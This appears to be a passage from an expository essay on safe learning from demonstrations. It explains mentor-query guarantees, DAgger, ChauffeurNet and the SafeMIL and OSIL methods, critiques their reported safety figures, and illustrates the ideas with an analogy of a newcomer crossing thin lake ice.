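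In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) look for a guarantee that does not require a model of the whole world. At each step, the learner either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance μ of avoiding catastrophe, and the learner's chance of surviving T steps is the product of these chances. Small risks therefore compound. If μ is 0.999 at every step, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. The *regret* is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's.

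The first result is that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose that all possible situations fall into 10,000 groups, and that the right action in one group gives no clue about any other. After 1,000 questions, the learner has to guess in at least 9,000 groups and gets about half of them wrong. If each wrong step carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, the learner's chance of avoiding one for a million steps is at most about 1 in 77,000.

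A positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other is *local generalisation*:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a fixed number. The left side is the change in safety if the learner, in situation x, takes the mentor's action from x′. This change must be small when x and x′ are similar.

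The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method and asks a few questions at random. It also asks whenever the action it proposes is one that the mentor has never shown in a sufficiently similar situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) and the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. For a million steps, these expressions give:

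| Features | Questions | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

The omitted factors would make the bounds looser, although a real learner might need far fewer questions than a worst-case bound allows. With ten features, the guarantee is of little practical use at this length, because the learner would ask about seven steps in ten and could still be much less safe than its mentor.

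Avoiding catastrophe is also easier than doing a task well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to reward in worlds where some actions cannot be undone. In the paper's example, one untried action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever. A learner without help can't tell which is which, so trying either one risks permanently low reward, and trying neither means missing the high reward. Earlier guarantees often measured a learner's performance only from wherever it had ended up, so a learner that had chosen badly could still count as successful. The new guarantee compares the learner with a mentor who started from the same place.

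On the lake, both guarantees depend on how the newcomer describes a situation. If the description includes position, the north bay is far from every earlier answer, so the newcomer stops at its edge and asks. If it includes only the look of the ice, the bay resembles the ice on the way to the huts, so the newcomer walks on without asking. Two places with the same description can then have very different risks, which violates local generalisation. Asking a mentor who does not know about the spring does not help either, because the newcomer is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor.

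### Recovering from small errors

If walkers always keep 3 m away from a round patch of thin ice with a radius of 5 m, the circle without footprints has a radius of 8 m and covers 2.6 times the patch's area. If gusts of wind push some walkers 2 m closer and they all get back safely, the circle shrinks to a radius of 6 m and covers 1.4 times the patch's area.

How people recover after being pushed off course also helps show where the danger is. A walker blown towards the patch may turn back at once, but may not bother to correct course if blown the same distance the other way. If people were just following a familiar path, we would expect them to return in much the same way from both sides. When a skater or a car recovers, we also learn that its position and speed still left time to stop, at least in those conditions. That state is therefore outside the backward reachable tube for a body that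 moves in the same way.

Researchers first used recoveries mainly to make imitation more reliable. A program that copies a driver makes small mistakes, drifts into positions the driver never demonstrated, and then makes larger mistakes. In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced DAgger, in which the program drives and an expert labels the states it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The program retrains on these labels and drives again. This provides corrections where the program needs them, but collecting them on a real road means letting the program make mistakes while it drives the car.

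Waymo's ChauffeurNet, published in 2018, avoided that risk by adding errors to recorded drives afterwards. Its developers shifted the car's position partway through a drive and constructed a smooth path back. Imitation alone had not been enough, even with 30 million examples. But ChauffeurNet did not have to infer where the hazards were, because the recordings contained the positions of the road and other road users, and its training also penalised leaving the road or overlapping with another road user. The recoveries were also synthetic, so they provided no new evidence about how a driver would have reacted.

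The same applies to the noisy action sequences that Zhang and colleagues imagined in 2026, which show where a disturbance might lead but include no recovery. By contrast, the observers in Nguyen and colleagues' furniture-carrying example saw a real correction.

A near miss is possible only if people can approach the danger and still escape. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe becomes unsafe almost instantly. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that what the model learns carries over. Ice sometimes cracks audibly before it breaks, but a walker can't count on a warning. Pushing people towards the patch to measure the danger would be unacceptable, so the newcomer would have to wait for the wind to push them.

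### A few trajectories that ended badly

Suppose somebody did fall in last winter, and the newcomer knows the route but not where along it the ice broke. *Multiple-instance learning* deals with labels like this, which apply to a group of items, called a bag, instead of to each item. In the usual version, a bag is positive if it contains at least one positive item. If the bag is a walk and the items are its squares, then at least one square must be unsafe, which is the same condition that Chou and colleagues placed on untaken routes. But here the evidence is an accident, so the newcomer no longer has to assume that the detours were rational. If other people have safely crossed 18 of the route's 20 squares in the same conditions, the ice must have broken on one of the other two.

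*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses larger bags. Its learner receives 50 trajectories that earned high reward but broke the safety limit, and 200 unlabelled ones, some safe and some not. Each bag contains 128 short pieces of these trajectories. A neural network gives every step a cost between 0 and 1, and a bag's score is the average total cost of its pieces. Training pushes the scores of bags from the unsafe set above those of bags from the unlabelled set.

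Large bags make this comparison more reliable. If one unlabelled trajectory in ten is safe, a bag of 16 whole trajectories includes at least one safe trajectory 81 per cent of the time, and a bag of 128 almost always does. The proof also assumes that the bad trajectories all have similar costs.

The comparison can locate danger because steps that are equally common in both sets cancel out. Suppose every bad walk crosses the patch, half of the unlabelled walks do, and everyone starts at the jetty. Raising the penalty for the jetty raises both sets' average penalties equally, but raising the penalty for the patch raises the bad walks' average more. If everyone who crosses the patch, and no one else, also passes an old boathouse, the boathouse gets the same penalty as the patch. The final policy copies the unlabelled trajectories, giving less weight to those with a high learned penalty.

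Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL was 3.7 times safer than the best competing method. On each of six tasks, they subtracted the cost of a reference program that had access to the true costs and rewards, then compared SafeMIL's remaining cost with the best competitor's.

| Task | SafeMIL's cost above the reference | Best competitor's | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 1.19 | 6.91 | 5.54 |
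| Swimmer, speed limit | 10.16 | 60.43 | 5.97 |
| Ant, speed limit | 0.86 | 25.68 | 29.88 |
| Reach goals past hazards | 5.61 | 10.33 | 1.86 |
| Circle within boundaries | 39.18 | 4.83 | 0.12 |
| Press the right buttons | −10.26 | −15.41 | 0.51 |

The 3.7 figure is the median of the last column. SafeMIL did worse than the best competitor on two tasks, and in the circling task its excess cost was about eight times as high. Subtracting the reference cost also inflates some of the ratios. If the ant's reference cost were 16.5, the average of the safe demonstrations, the total costs would be about 17 for SafeMIL and 42 for the best competitor, a 2.4-fold improvement instead of a 30-fold one. The speed-limit results are still good, but the 3.7 figure doesn't mean that SafeMIL had 3.7 times fewer violations.

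The test data also made the distinction easier. Burnwal and colleagues took the bad trajectories from the highest-cost quarter of the benchmark and the safe ones from the lowest-cost quarter, leaving out those in between. Their follow-up, *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026), includes the middle. It also learns to predict the long-term cost of an action, so the policy can avoid steps that lead to trouble later. Averaged over the same six tasks, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times safer than the best competing method on a similar relative scale. OSIL was not compared with SafeMIL, so we can't tell from the two figures which method is safer.

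OSIL still beat its competitors in the circling task with only five bad trajectories instead of 50, although it was less safe than it had been with 50. It also beat them when 20 per cent of the bad set was mislabelled. But when the researchers mixed low-reward trajectories into the bad set, leaving fewer examples of unsafe behaviour, none of the methods learned to act safely in either of the two tasks tested.

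The bad set also has to cover the relevant hazards. If a hazard causes one accident in 100, a set of 50 independent accidents has a 61 per cent chance of including none from it, and a set of five has a 95 per cent chance. Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn to avoid bad behaviour that is missing from the data.

### One spring under the north bay

Suppose an underwater spring has thinned the ice in the middle of the north bay, but the surface there looks like the rest of the lake. A hut has just opened on the far shore, and the newcomer wants to know whether to walk straight to it.

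| Extra information | Would it reveal the spring? |
|---|---|
| A fisherman's walk across the bay, at the newcomer's request | Yes, if he knows about the spring and goes round it |
| An answer about an imagined walk | Yes, if the person knows the bay and the question makes the route clear |
| Help in unfamiliar places | Yes, if the newcomer treats a new position as unfamiliar and the mentor knows about the spring |
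| Recoveries on the usual routes | No, because a small push does not carry anyone into the bay |
| Fifty accidents | Only if at least one happened in the bay |

The fisherman's detour would show roughly where the dangerous area begins on the side he passes. A direct answer could also give the reason, from which the newcomer would learn whether a week of hard frost makes any difference. Recoveries and accidents elsewhere could improve the map of the patch near the huts, but the newcomer would know no more about the bay.

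If nobody on the lake knows about the spring, the newcomer can't learn about it by asking for a walk, an answer or help. Twenty fishermen who have never been to the bay could all say it is safe, and the newcomer would be more confident but no better informed. The newcomer could find the thinning without relying on what anyone believes by drilling test holes, starting from the solid ice at the edge and measuring each time before moving forward.
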